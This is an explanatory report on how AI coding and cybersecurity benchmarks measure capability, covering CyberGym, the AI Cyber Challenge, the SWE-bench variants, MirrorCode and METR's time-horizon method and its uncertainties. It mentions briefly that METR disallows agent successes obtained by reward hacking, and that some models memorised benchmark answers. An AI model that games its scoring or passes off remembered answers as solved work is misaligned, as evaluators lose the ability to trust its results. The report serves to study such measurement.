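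Newer models have passed these scores. In September 2026, OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reported 85.4% for that model and 79.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports each model's best result across reasoning settings. In June it had reported 63.1% for GPT-5.5, five points more than Lee and colleagues measured, so its figures aren't directly comparable with theirs.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

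Each task in CyberGym and SEC-bench Pro involves one flaw. The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, required systems that could search many projects and repair the flaws they found. The systems combined language models with fuzzing and other conventional tools. In the final, seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, though the teams had spent much of the previous two years building them. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source software. They wrote most of these flaws by hand, so the models could not have seen them in training.

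The finalists in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 of those they found. The often-quoted figure of 77%, which Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* reported in August 2025, is based on DARPA's earlier count of 70 planted flaws. A correction to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reduced that count to 63.

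Both percentages include every flaw that at least one of the seven systems found, so they can be much higher than any single system's result. In one CyberGym experiment, four different agents running on GPT-4.1 together solved almost twice as many tasks as the best of them did alone.

The final scores depended on reliability as much as on skill at finding flaws. Team Atlanta won with nearly 80% more points than the runner-up. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the differences between teams to whether their systems kept running. The second- and third-place systems stopped making progress partway through, probably because one project needed about a terabyte of disk space.

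To find out what the language models added, Zhang and colleagues tried ordinary fuzzing on the same 63 flaws. It found 34 of them (30 of the 40 in C programs, but only four of the 23 in Java programs). Six of the seven systems each found between seven and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed. Together they found 22 such flaws, and for 15 of them the organisers had told the systems which recent code change to examine. The models were also good at producing inputs in complicated formats, which random generation rarely gets right.

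Repairs were much harder to score than crashes. Zhang and colleagues asked Claude Code to repair the planted flaws and gave it the inputs that triggered them. It produced 53 repairs that passed every automatic check, but experts judged 20 of these wrong. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did.

The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, while Zhang and colleagues count 25.

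### Remembered flaws and missing ones

A model may do well on an old flaw because it read about it in training, a problem that also affects coding tests. Wang, Shi and colleagues checked for this by comparing each model's results on flaws published before and after its training data ended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 11.9% of the earlier flaws and 12.5% of the later ones. GPT-4.1 dropped from 9.7% to 5.6%, but it was tested on only 142 later flaws, and the difference was not statistically significant.

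This is reassuring about the models of 2025 but is weak evidence about today's. Every flaw in CyberGym was public by April 2025, so a recent model may have seen all of them and their fixes. OpenAI gives a more recent comparison from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original version and 39.0% on a new one that OpenAI built from flaws published between June and August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The newer flaws may be harder, so memorization may not explain the whole drop. Even so, Astra's lead over Sol on the new version is better evidence of progress than its perfect score on the old one.

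The tests also cover some kinds of flaw much better than others. CyberGym consists of errors that sanitizers can detect, mostly memory errors in C and C++ programs. Memory errors make up more than 70% of severe vulnerabilities, according to reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. But sanitizers won't report a website that shows one customer another customer's records, because it doesn't crash. The AI Cyber Challenge covered a wider range, including Java flaws that let an attacker run commands or reach forbidden files, but its organisers still needed inputs that produced a visible failure.

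### Tests that the latest models have nearly exhausted

CyberGym's level 1 no longer separates the best models well. depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* argues that a test can stop being useful before any model reaches 100%, because some of the remaining failures come from the test's own setup. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gives no CyberGym score. Astra scores 85.4% on SEC-bench Pro, which leaves little room for higher scores.

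High scores have already hidden real differences between models. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview are less than two points apart on CyberGym. Epoch AI found that scores were close to the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare the two, even though Mythos Preview was much better at developing attacks. By July 2026, shortly before a US deadline for new testing standards, Constantin (2026) was describing this as a general problem in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*. Carlini and colleagues had already turned to searching for unknown flaws, which uncovered a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg.

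Low scores have also become harder to interpret. In a November 2026 Vals AI test of finding and repairing vulnerabilities, GPT-6 Astra scored 41%, while the small model GLM 5.3 Flash scored 68%. Astra's listed time was about four minutes, compared with 36 for GLM. The public version of Astra refuses some advanced security work, so its score may reflect its safeguards more than its ability.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a test on real systems with no planted flaws, in which a model may have to discover a new vulnerability to succeed. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the easy, medium and hard challenges, but most of the medium and hard ones remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top category.

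## Coding tests that require changes across several files

Changing a program differs from finding a single input that triggers a crash, because the new code has to do what was asked without breaking the code around it. Most published tests of this ability follow SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark. Researchers take a problem that programmers have already solved, give an agent the code from before it was solved, and use the programmers' own tests to check whether the agent's solution works.

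### One task from start to finish

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes a task from Open Library, a project that aims to have a web page for every published book. The site looks up missing book details on Amazon and in a database called ISBNdb. When neither has them, the site is left with poor records. The task starts with an issue, a written request to add Google Books as a fallback.

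The agent receives the repository (all the project's files), the issue, and a list of requirements that people wrote for the benchmark. To meet them, it has to edit at least four files. In one file, it must add Google Books to the list of sources the site accepts. In another, it must write a function that fetches a book's record from Google. It also has to change the code that merges new details into an existing record, so that identifiers are added instead of overwriting the old ones, and change a script that imports books in batches so that it no longer goes straight to Amazon. Each edit looks manageable by itself, but if the agent forgets the list of sources, the site won't recognise the records that the new function fetches.

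After the agent submits its changes, the hidden tests run. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass if the new feature works. Others passed on the old code and must still pass, to check that the changes didn't break existing features. The agent gets no credit if any test fails.

### Why developers gave up SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench had 2,294 issues from 12 Python projects, and an early agent solved 12.5% of them. Some issues were too vague to solve, and some tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a cleaner subset of 500 tasks, which experienced engineers had selected from the 1,699 they reviewed. Developers then reported scores on this subset with almost every major model release. By early 2026 the best score had reached 80.9%, up only six points in six months.

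In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, faulty tests and memorised solutions. Engineers had examined 138 tasks that an older OpenAI model, o3, did not reliably solve in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so an agent that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails. In another, the issue describes one bug, but the tests also check fixes for two others.

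There is also concrete evidence of memorisation. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about the tasks, and each could recite parts of some of them. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the issue and the human-written fix when given only a task's identification number. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them requires a parameter that the issue doesn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. These examples show that models remember some answers, but not how many points this adds to their scores.

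The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set. That is well above the 5–10% that Epoch AI once estimated. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

Claude Mythos Preview's score of 93.9%, from April 2026, is hard to interpret for the same reason. The model failed about 30 of the 500 tasks on average, so it must have passed at least 50 of the 82 that OpenAI had judged faulty. It may have remembered some answers and guessed others from conventions in the surrounding code. OpenAI may also have overestimated how hard some of the tasks were.

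### SWE-bench Pro

Deng and colleagues at the data company Scale AI designed SWE-bench Pro to be harder to memorise and closer to professional work. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. The human-written solutions change an average of 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, whereas 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need only one or two changed lines.

The tasks fall into three sets. The public set, which almost all published scores refer to, has 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects. Another 858 tasks, from 12 other open-source projects, stay private so researchers can later check whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones. The remaining 276 come from 18 private repositories that Scale AI bought from start-ups. For the two open-source sets, the researchers chose projects whose licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code. They expected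 these licences to discourage AI companies from training on the code, but a licence can't guarantee that.

In early results, success rates were fairly stable on single-file tasks and fell sharply as the number of files rose. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 still solved over 10% of tasks involving ten or more files, while the open models solved almost none, though there were only 20 to 30 such tasks. GPT-5 also did worse on private code from start-ups. It solved 15.7% of those tasks, compared with 25.9% of the public ones when each attempt could cost at most $2, and 41.8% in a test without that cap. The start-up code may be more difficult, or the models may have benefited from training on the public projects.

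When Deng and colleagues removed the requirements and the names of the functions that the tests call, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. Much of that drop probably came from reasonable solutions that didn't match what the tests expected. The benchmark therefore measures how well an agent carries out a detailed specification. It doesn't measure how well the agent works out what a vague request means, which programmers often have to do first.

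Scores on the public set have since risen steeply, according to figures from Anthropic and LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro, public set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 53.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | – | 58.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 77.8% |
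| Claude Fable 5 | – | 80.3% |

Mythos Preview's lead of 24 points over Opus 4.6 is far too large to be luck. Anthropic also checked whether memorisation could explain it. A Claude model compared each solution with the human-written one and estimated the probability that the solution came from memory, using signs such as identical comments. Anthropic then removed every task on which any model's solution looked suspicious. At a strict setting, which removed 8–15% of the tasks in each version of SWE-bench, the lead shrank by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview seems to have memorised some of the harder tasks, and the check would probably miss a solution that used a remembered idea in different wording. Still, there would have to be a great deal of undetected memorisation to explain the remaining 21 points. *How good is Mythos?*, an outside analysis, puts the model's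 score about three months ahead of the trend, with considerable uncertainty.

OpenAI has since withdrawn its support for SWE-bench Pro too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 of them broken, while a separate review by five human engineers per task found 249. OpenAI therefore estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. It had an interest in the outcome, since GPT-5.5 Pro trailed Claude Fable 5 by more than 20 points on the benchmark, but the engineers found more broken tasks than its own review did.

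Some broken tasks lower scores because their tests are so strict that they reject good solutions, and others raise scores because their tests are so weak that incomplete solutions pass. Fable 5 scored 80.3%, so it failed about 144 tasks. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, it must have passed at least 56 of them. Broken tasks could in principle also account for Mythos Preview's whole 24-point lead over Opus 4.6. That is unlikely, because Anthropic saw similar gains on internal tests that no model had trained on, but the lead is still not an exact measure of progress.

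OpenAI also notes that the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The lower figure matches GPT-5's result at medium reasoning effort under the $2 cap. At high effort, GPT-5 gained 16 points when tested without the cap, so larger budgets probably account for part of the rise.

Results on private code are lower. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports September tests on code licensed from companies, with tasks such as correcting bills, calculating taxes and moving customers to a new system. Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Each of the eight combinations of model and harness attempted every task eight times, which makes the scores on those tasks more precise. But the benchmark has only ten tasks, and a different ten could give very different results.

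### Rebuilding a whole program

In MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, agents have to recreate an entire program without seeing its code. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* page lists 25 target programs, including tools for compression, cryptography and biology. An agent can run the original program any number of times, and it also gets the documentation and some example tests. It has to decide how to structure and divide the code, and write it in a specified programming language.

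The agent's program must then produce exactly the same output as the original in hundreds or thousands of tests. About a third of the tests are hidden, so a program that only stores the answers to the visible ones will fail. Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if every test passes. The agent has no internet access, and the original program isn't available during scoring, so the new one can't call it.

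The best-known result is for gotree, a set of tools for working with evolutionary trees that has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours at a cost of $251. Epoch estimates, with wide uncertainty, that an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, missing one unusual case in a command for handling dates. They therefore failed the task under Epoch's rule, although Epoch reasonably describes them as near-perfect.

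Opus 4.7 led the benchmark at its release with 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Import AI (2026) quotes the researchers' finding that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could manage only simpler programs, such as a calendar tool. The run in The Decoder's headline cost $2,600 and ran for 19 days without human help. No model could solve the most complex tasks. Epoch's current leaderboard leaves out the small programs and allows up to ten billion tokens and seven days per attempt, so its scores aren't comparable with the original 56%.

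Memorisation is a concern here too, because the target programs are open source and models have probably seen them in training. Epoch found no signs of memorisation for several programs that agents rebuilt, and found signs of it for others that they failed to rebuild. This suggests that memorisation wasn't the main reason for success, though Epoch doesn't rule out that it helped.

In MirrorCode, agents can use the original program to settle any question about what the new one should do, an advantage programmers rarely have. Other tests of large projects have produced much lower scores. Mercor's *ProgramBench* leaderboard also covers rebuilding programs from their behaviour and documentation, with targets as large as the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. Its highest score is 4.3%, compared with 56% on MirrorCode, and the difference may reflect larger targets, less feedback during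 the work, or both. The 20 tasks in *SWE-Marathon* (2026) cover software engineering and related technical work. Runs averaged 27.2 million tokens, and the frontier agents of June 2026 solved fewer than 30% of the tasks.

### How the leading models compare

Because many tests are imperfect, a combined score can be more useful than any single one. The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates a model's general capability from its results on many benchmarks, giving more weight to success on difficult ones. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, with no maximum. A separate version uses only software-engineering benchmarks.

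Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 has 167 points on the software-engineering index and GPT-6 Astra has 164. On the general index, Astra leads with 166 points to Fable 5.1's 164. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) shows the same pattern in most generations of Claude models, which have done better on coding than their general level would suggest. A three-point lead is small, since 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5, released about 14 months later. The index can't correct faults in the benchmarks it combines, and it measures how difficult tasks are for AI models, which may differ from how difficult they are for people.

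Both companies have since released newer models. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but calls it bad at software engineering. The paper's 206 tasks cover 11 fields, so a judgement about one field rests on an average of only about 19 tasks.

A high rank on such an index also doesn't guarantee acceptable work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six, including the two at the top of the general index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

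### What maintainers rejected

Hidden tests check code only by running it, but a project's maintainers also read it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a study in which four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs). Two of them maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one the documentation tool Sphinx and one the testing tool pytest, all projects in SWE-bench Verified. The pull requests covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.7 and 4.5), Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.

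The researchers mixed in 47 of the original human-written solutions without saying who had written each one. They asked the maintainers to decide as they would in normal work, with two differences. The usual automatic checks weren't available for such old versions of the code, so the researchers told the maintainers that the solutions had passed tests. The maintainers also had to overlook missing tests in the pull requests, which favoured the agents.

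The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human solutions, although all of them had originally been merged. Reviewers evidently disagree, or standards have changed. To adjust for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers would merge a model's solutions to 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the hidden tests. Maintainers would not have merged about half of the solutions that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The 68% is uncertain because it is based on only 47 solutions, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 54% and 80%. The lower the true rate, the smaller the adjusted gap.

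The maintainers gave three main kinds of reason for rejecting a solution:

- **It didn't properly fix the problem.** Hidden tests check particular cases, so a solution can handle all of them and still have bugs in others.
- **It broke something else.** The tests for existing features catch only damage that somebody thought to test for. In a large project, one part often relies on behaviour in another that no test covers.
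- **The code was poor.** Some solutions were too long or ignored the project's conventions. Two programs can behave identically in every test although one is far harder to read, and the maintainers are the ones who have to repair and extend it later.

The reasons for failure varied by model. Claude Opus 4 got barely more solutions accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its rejected solutions passed the tests and failed only on code quality, where the older model would have failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models on code quality.

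To check whether maintainers were rejecting good work over minor problems, METR also asked them how close each solution was to something they could merge, and counted anything above 80% as a success. About 85% of the human solutions met that threshold, but the models' scores were still roughly half of their scores on the hidden tests. The gap also appeared in all three projects. The evidence that it is growing over time is much weaker, and the trend is no longer statistically significant when the analysis includes only models that were the best available at their release.

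The choice of judge affects a model's time horizon even more. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimated horizon is about 50 minutes based on the hidden tests, but about eight minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. METR trusts the direction of this difference more than the exact times, because most tasks in Verified are too similar in length for a good estimate.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. The human solutions in the study had already been revised this way, and the maintainers may have recognised some of them. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the problems with style and conventions. METR still considers benchmarks useful for comparing models, but it objects to reading a score of 60% as the ability to resolve 60% of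 a real project's issues.

The study used one harness, and its newest model dates from autumn 2025, so "about half" is not an estimate for the frontier models of late 2026. The human solutions in the sample changed about 17 lines on average, far fewer than in SWE-bench Pro, so the acceptance rate for larger changes could be quite different.

Some newer benchmarks try to measure what the maintainers cared about. LLM Stats' *FrontierCode* page describes a test from the AI company Cognition that requires code to work and to meet the standards of a high-quality professional project. Claude Fable 5 scored 46.3% on it, compared with 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. The two tests also use different tasks, so the stricter standards may explain only part of the difference.

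## Measuring tasks by how long they take people

Scores on different coding tests, such as 80% on one and 46% on another, aren't directly comparable because each depends on how hard the tasks are. METR's time horizons avoid this problem by expressing every model's result as a task length, measured by how long the task takes people. This puts models from 2019, which failed almost every task, on the same scale as models from 2026, which complete almost all of them. The scale's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the human times.

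### How METR estimates a horizon

METR starts with tasks that a program can score. The suite it used for most of 2026 has 228 of them, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest more than 20 hours.

METR then pays professionals to do the tasks and times them. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR, and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. A typical task has about four human attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical study of METR's data. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average would be two and a half. When METR has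 no usable human time for a task, it uses an estimate, usually from someone who knows the field.

METR then picks a harness for the agent and uses a small separate set of tasks to fix technical faults before running the agent six to eight times on each task in the main suite. Reviewers check suspicious runs and disallow any successes that came from reward hacking.

The last step is to fit a curve that predicts success from human time:

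success probability = σ(β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *t* is the task's length in human time, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the expression inside σ is zero, so the predicted chance of success is 50%. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two counts as much as going from 10 to 20. For each model, METR finds the *h* and β that best match the observed successes and failures. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that near-copies don't dominate the result. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

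METR estimates how uncertain a horizon is by repeatedly drawing random samples from its task families, tasks and runs, and refitting the curve each time. If leaving out a few families changes the horizon a lot, the confidence interval will be wide.

### A worked example

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, is a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the report's time horizons as 12 hours at 50% success (range 5 to 61 hours) and 1.5 hours at 80% success (range 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes).

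Those two central figures are enough to work out the whole curve. Twelve hours is eight times 1.5 hours, or three doublings, so log₂ *h* − log₂ *t* is 3 for a task of 1.5 hours. The function σ reaches 0.8 when its input is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.386. So 3β = 1.386, and β is about 0.46. (METR's own notes use natural logarithms throughout, which makes β about 0.67 for the same curve.)

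| Task length in human time | Calculation | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | σ(0.46 × 3) | 80% |
| 3 hours | σ(0.46 × 2) | 72% |
| 6 hours | σ(0.46 × 1) | 61% |
| 12 hours | σ(0) | 50% |
| 24 hours | σ(−0.46 × 1) | 39% |
| 48 hours | σ(−0.46 × 2) | 28% |

Success declines more slowly than it would with the constant failure rate in Ord's first calculation, which would give 25% at 24 hours and 6% at 48. The slower decline partly reflects how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. The 28% figure for 48 hours is an uncertain extrapolation, because METR's suite had no task longer than 30 hours.

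The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon are a person's working time. The agent's running time isn't used in the calculation, although people often take the figure to mean that an agent can run unattended for 12 hours. Agents usually need less time than people, partly because they often write code in one go and have to look up less. Similarly, the 19-day MirrorCode run doesn't show that a model can complete a job that would take an engineer 19 days.

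Another easy mistake is to quote a time horizon without its 50% success rate. For someone who needs a model to succeed four times out of five, the relevant figure in this example is 1.5 hours. Trying each task several times also won't raise a 50% success rate to near-certainty. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, a model's runs at the same task either all succeeded or all failed. If each run were an independent draw from METR's curve, this would happen only about 60% of the time.

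### How the models outgrew the tasks

METR introduced the method in March 2025 with 170 tasks. The horizon had doubled roughly every seven months, from about two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to just under an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

By the end of 2025, the best models were succeeding at most of the longer tasks in METR's suite, which left too few difficult tasks to measure how much the models were improving. *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026, describes the suite's first expansion. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, raising the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

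| Model | Horizon on the first suite (range) | Horizon on version 1.1 (range) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5 min (3 min – 10 min) | 4 min (2 min – 7 min) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min (28 min – 1 h 34 min) | 1 h (32 min – 1 h 46 min) |
| o3 | 1 h 34 min (48 min – 2 h 45 min) | 2 h 1 min (1 h 14 min – 3 h 21 min) |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min (1 h 8 min – 4 h 41 min) | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min – 8 h) |
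| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 50 min – 21 h 8 min) | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min – 12 h 9 min) |

The ranges for the best models narrowed, but the horizons also moved. GPT-5's rose by 55% and GPT-4's fell by 35%, even though the models hadn't changed. Progress looked faster because newer models now looked stronger and older ones weaker. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, so the choice of tasks changed the estimate by about a fifth. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

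In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had made its curves too shallow. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the table's figures for them are somewhat high. Claude Opus 4.6 then had the longest horizon, at almost exactly 12 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

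A model's horizon is the task length at which its success rate drops to half. METR can estimate it well only if the suite has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that. Because the suite has few tasks beyond 16 hours, METR sees too few failures. The data can rule out a horizon that is much too low but barely limit how high it could be, which is why the range of 5 to 61 hours in the Frontier Risk Report is lopsided.

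*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, an early 2026 essay by a METR staff member, had already predicted that METR might struggle to create software tasks long enough for the agents of late 2026. Its author guessed that the agents' time horizon on such tasks would be over 100 hours by the end of the year.

### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tested public models on skills that matter for speeding up AI research. Two weeks earlier, METR had studied that speed-up directly at one company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology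 Review, the November suite adds some tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones and others that are more open-ended.

Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures come from Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, who credits The Information for them. A doubling time of 3.6 months means growth of about ten times a year, compared with a little over three times at the original seven months. (Both articles give four months as the original plot's rate. That fits the models since 2023, but the 2025 paper's main result was seven months.)

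The new figures agree well with the old ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February. Seven months of growth at the new rate would raise that to about 46 hours, close to a working week, by September, when OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra. The two measurements used different tasks and the 12-hour figure was uncertain, so the agreement isn't proof, but a large break in the trend would probably have shown up.

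"About a week" is also much less exact than it sounds. If the uncertainty were a factor of two in each direction, as METR considered typical for its previous suite, a horizon of 40 hours could be anything from 20 to 80. If the figure refers to 50% success, as METR's headline figures usually do, the model would fail about half the time on tasks of that length, which the headline "AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work" leaves out. If the curve is also as shallow as in the worked example, the same model would reach 80% success only on tasks of about five hours.

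The models did worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI models, its researchers judged none of the proposals useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results cast more doubt on claims about automated research than a lower horizon would, because deciding what to test is a large part of research. A likely explanation is how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. This works well when a program can check the answer, as in coding or mathematics. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was right.

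The two judgment results deserve different weight because only the philosophical task has a human comparison. The failure to produce a useful test is harder to judge without knowing how often METR's researchers would approve a colleague's proposal, and experts who design tests for a living probably reject most ideas. Sayash Kapoor, who co-led the App Store experiment, welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised that the models fell short on them. Kapoor also thinks a full understanding will take much more work.

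### How much a few tasks matter

Critics had long pointed out that few tasks determine a leading model's horizon. In December 2025, the LessWrong user shash42 argued in *How to game the METR plot* that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most at the time, so one or two extra successes would raise a model's horizon considerably. Companies were also training their models on the skills these tasks tested, including machine learning and cybersecurity. A developer could therefore raise its model's horizon without making the model much better at anything else.

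METR (2026) gives an example of this sensitivity in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. It recalculated horizons without the roughly 15% of tasks that are publicly available online. Most models' 50% horizons moved by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to seven hours and 11 minutes. Removing a handful of long machine-learning tasks caused the drop. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of them, which Claude Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply good at this kind of work.

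METR replies that its confidence intervals already include this uncertainty, because they show how the estimate varies with the sample of tasks. That is a fair defence of the method, but most people who repeat the headline figure leave out the interval.

Failures on very short tasks can also distort a horizon, by raising the 50% estimate. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to nine, even though the new results were strictly better. The formula gives failure on a trivial task almost no probability, so a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower, which keeps it above 50% for longer. Removing them made the curve steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon but nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

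METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the data. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%, though these changes mostly stayed within the published intervals. The gap between what a model can do half the time and what it can do reliably may therefore be smaller than METR's standard curve suggests.

### Times that nobody measured

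Only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in version 1.1 had a measured human time, and METR estimated the rest. Across the whole suite, 29% of the times were estimates, but that figure understates how much the best models' horizons rely on estimates, because those horizons depend mostly on the long tasks.

METR compared its estimates with measured times on tasks that had both. It concluded that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length, so a task estimated at eight hours may really take two hours or 32. Measured times are also uncertain because some people take longer than others, with about 80% of individual attempts falling within a factor of three of the true length.

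Random errors of this size inflate the horizons of the best models. Tasks at the top of the scale are there partly because somebody overestimated them, so on average their true lengths are shorter than their labels. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and projected the trend back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to seven hours and 38 minutes. For frontier models more broadly, METR estimates a reduction of about 30%, though it can't rule out anything from zero to 60%. In a simpler check, METR treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, and recent horizons fell by only 10–15%.

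Accounting for failed human attempts moves the estimates in the opposite direction. Suppose four people try a task, two finish in three hours, and two give up after eight. METR records three hours, although a typical professional would evidently need longer. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that taking the failures into account raises horizons by 28–47%. That is about as large as METR's correction for noise, so it isn't clear whether the published horizons are too high or too low.

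ErnestScribbler's analysis, from 29 November 2026, also shows that the doubling time is the most secure part of METR's work, since it changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. But if METR's human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3. A published horizon of 12 hours could then be about five hours or about 28.

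If every task really takes half as long as METR thinks, the horizons of old and new models are both twice as long as they should be. The doubling time depends only on the ratio between them, which doesn't change. To change the doubling time, an error has to be proportionally larger or smaller for longer tasks. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such an error by assigning stronger professionals to harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they would be for an average professional. METR would then be underestimating how fast horizons grow. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this with public data and has asked METR for the information.

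### Whether an hour always means the same thing

Even if the human times were perfectly accurate, equal steps on the scale might not be equal increases in difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for 26 models and compared this with the human times. Overall, longer tasks were harder for the models, as METR assumes, but tasks between about two and 30 minutes were roughly equally hard. Going from three to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

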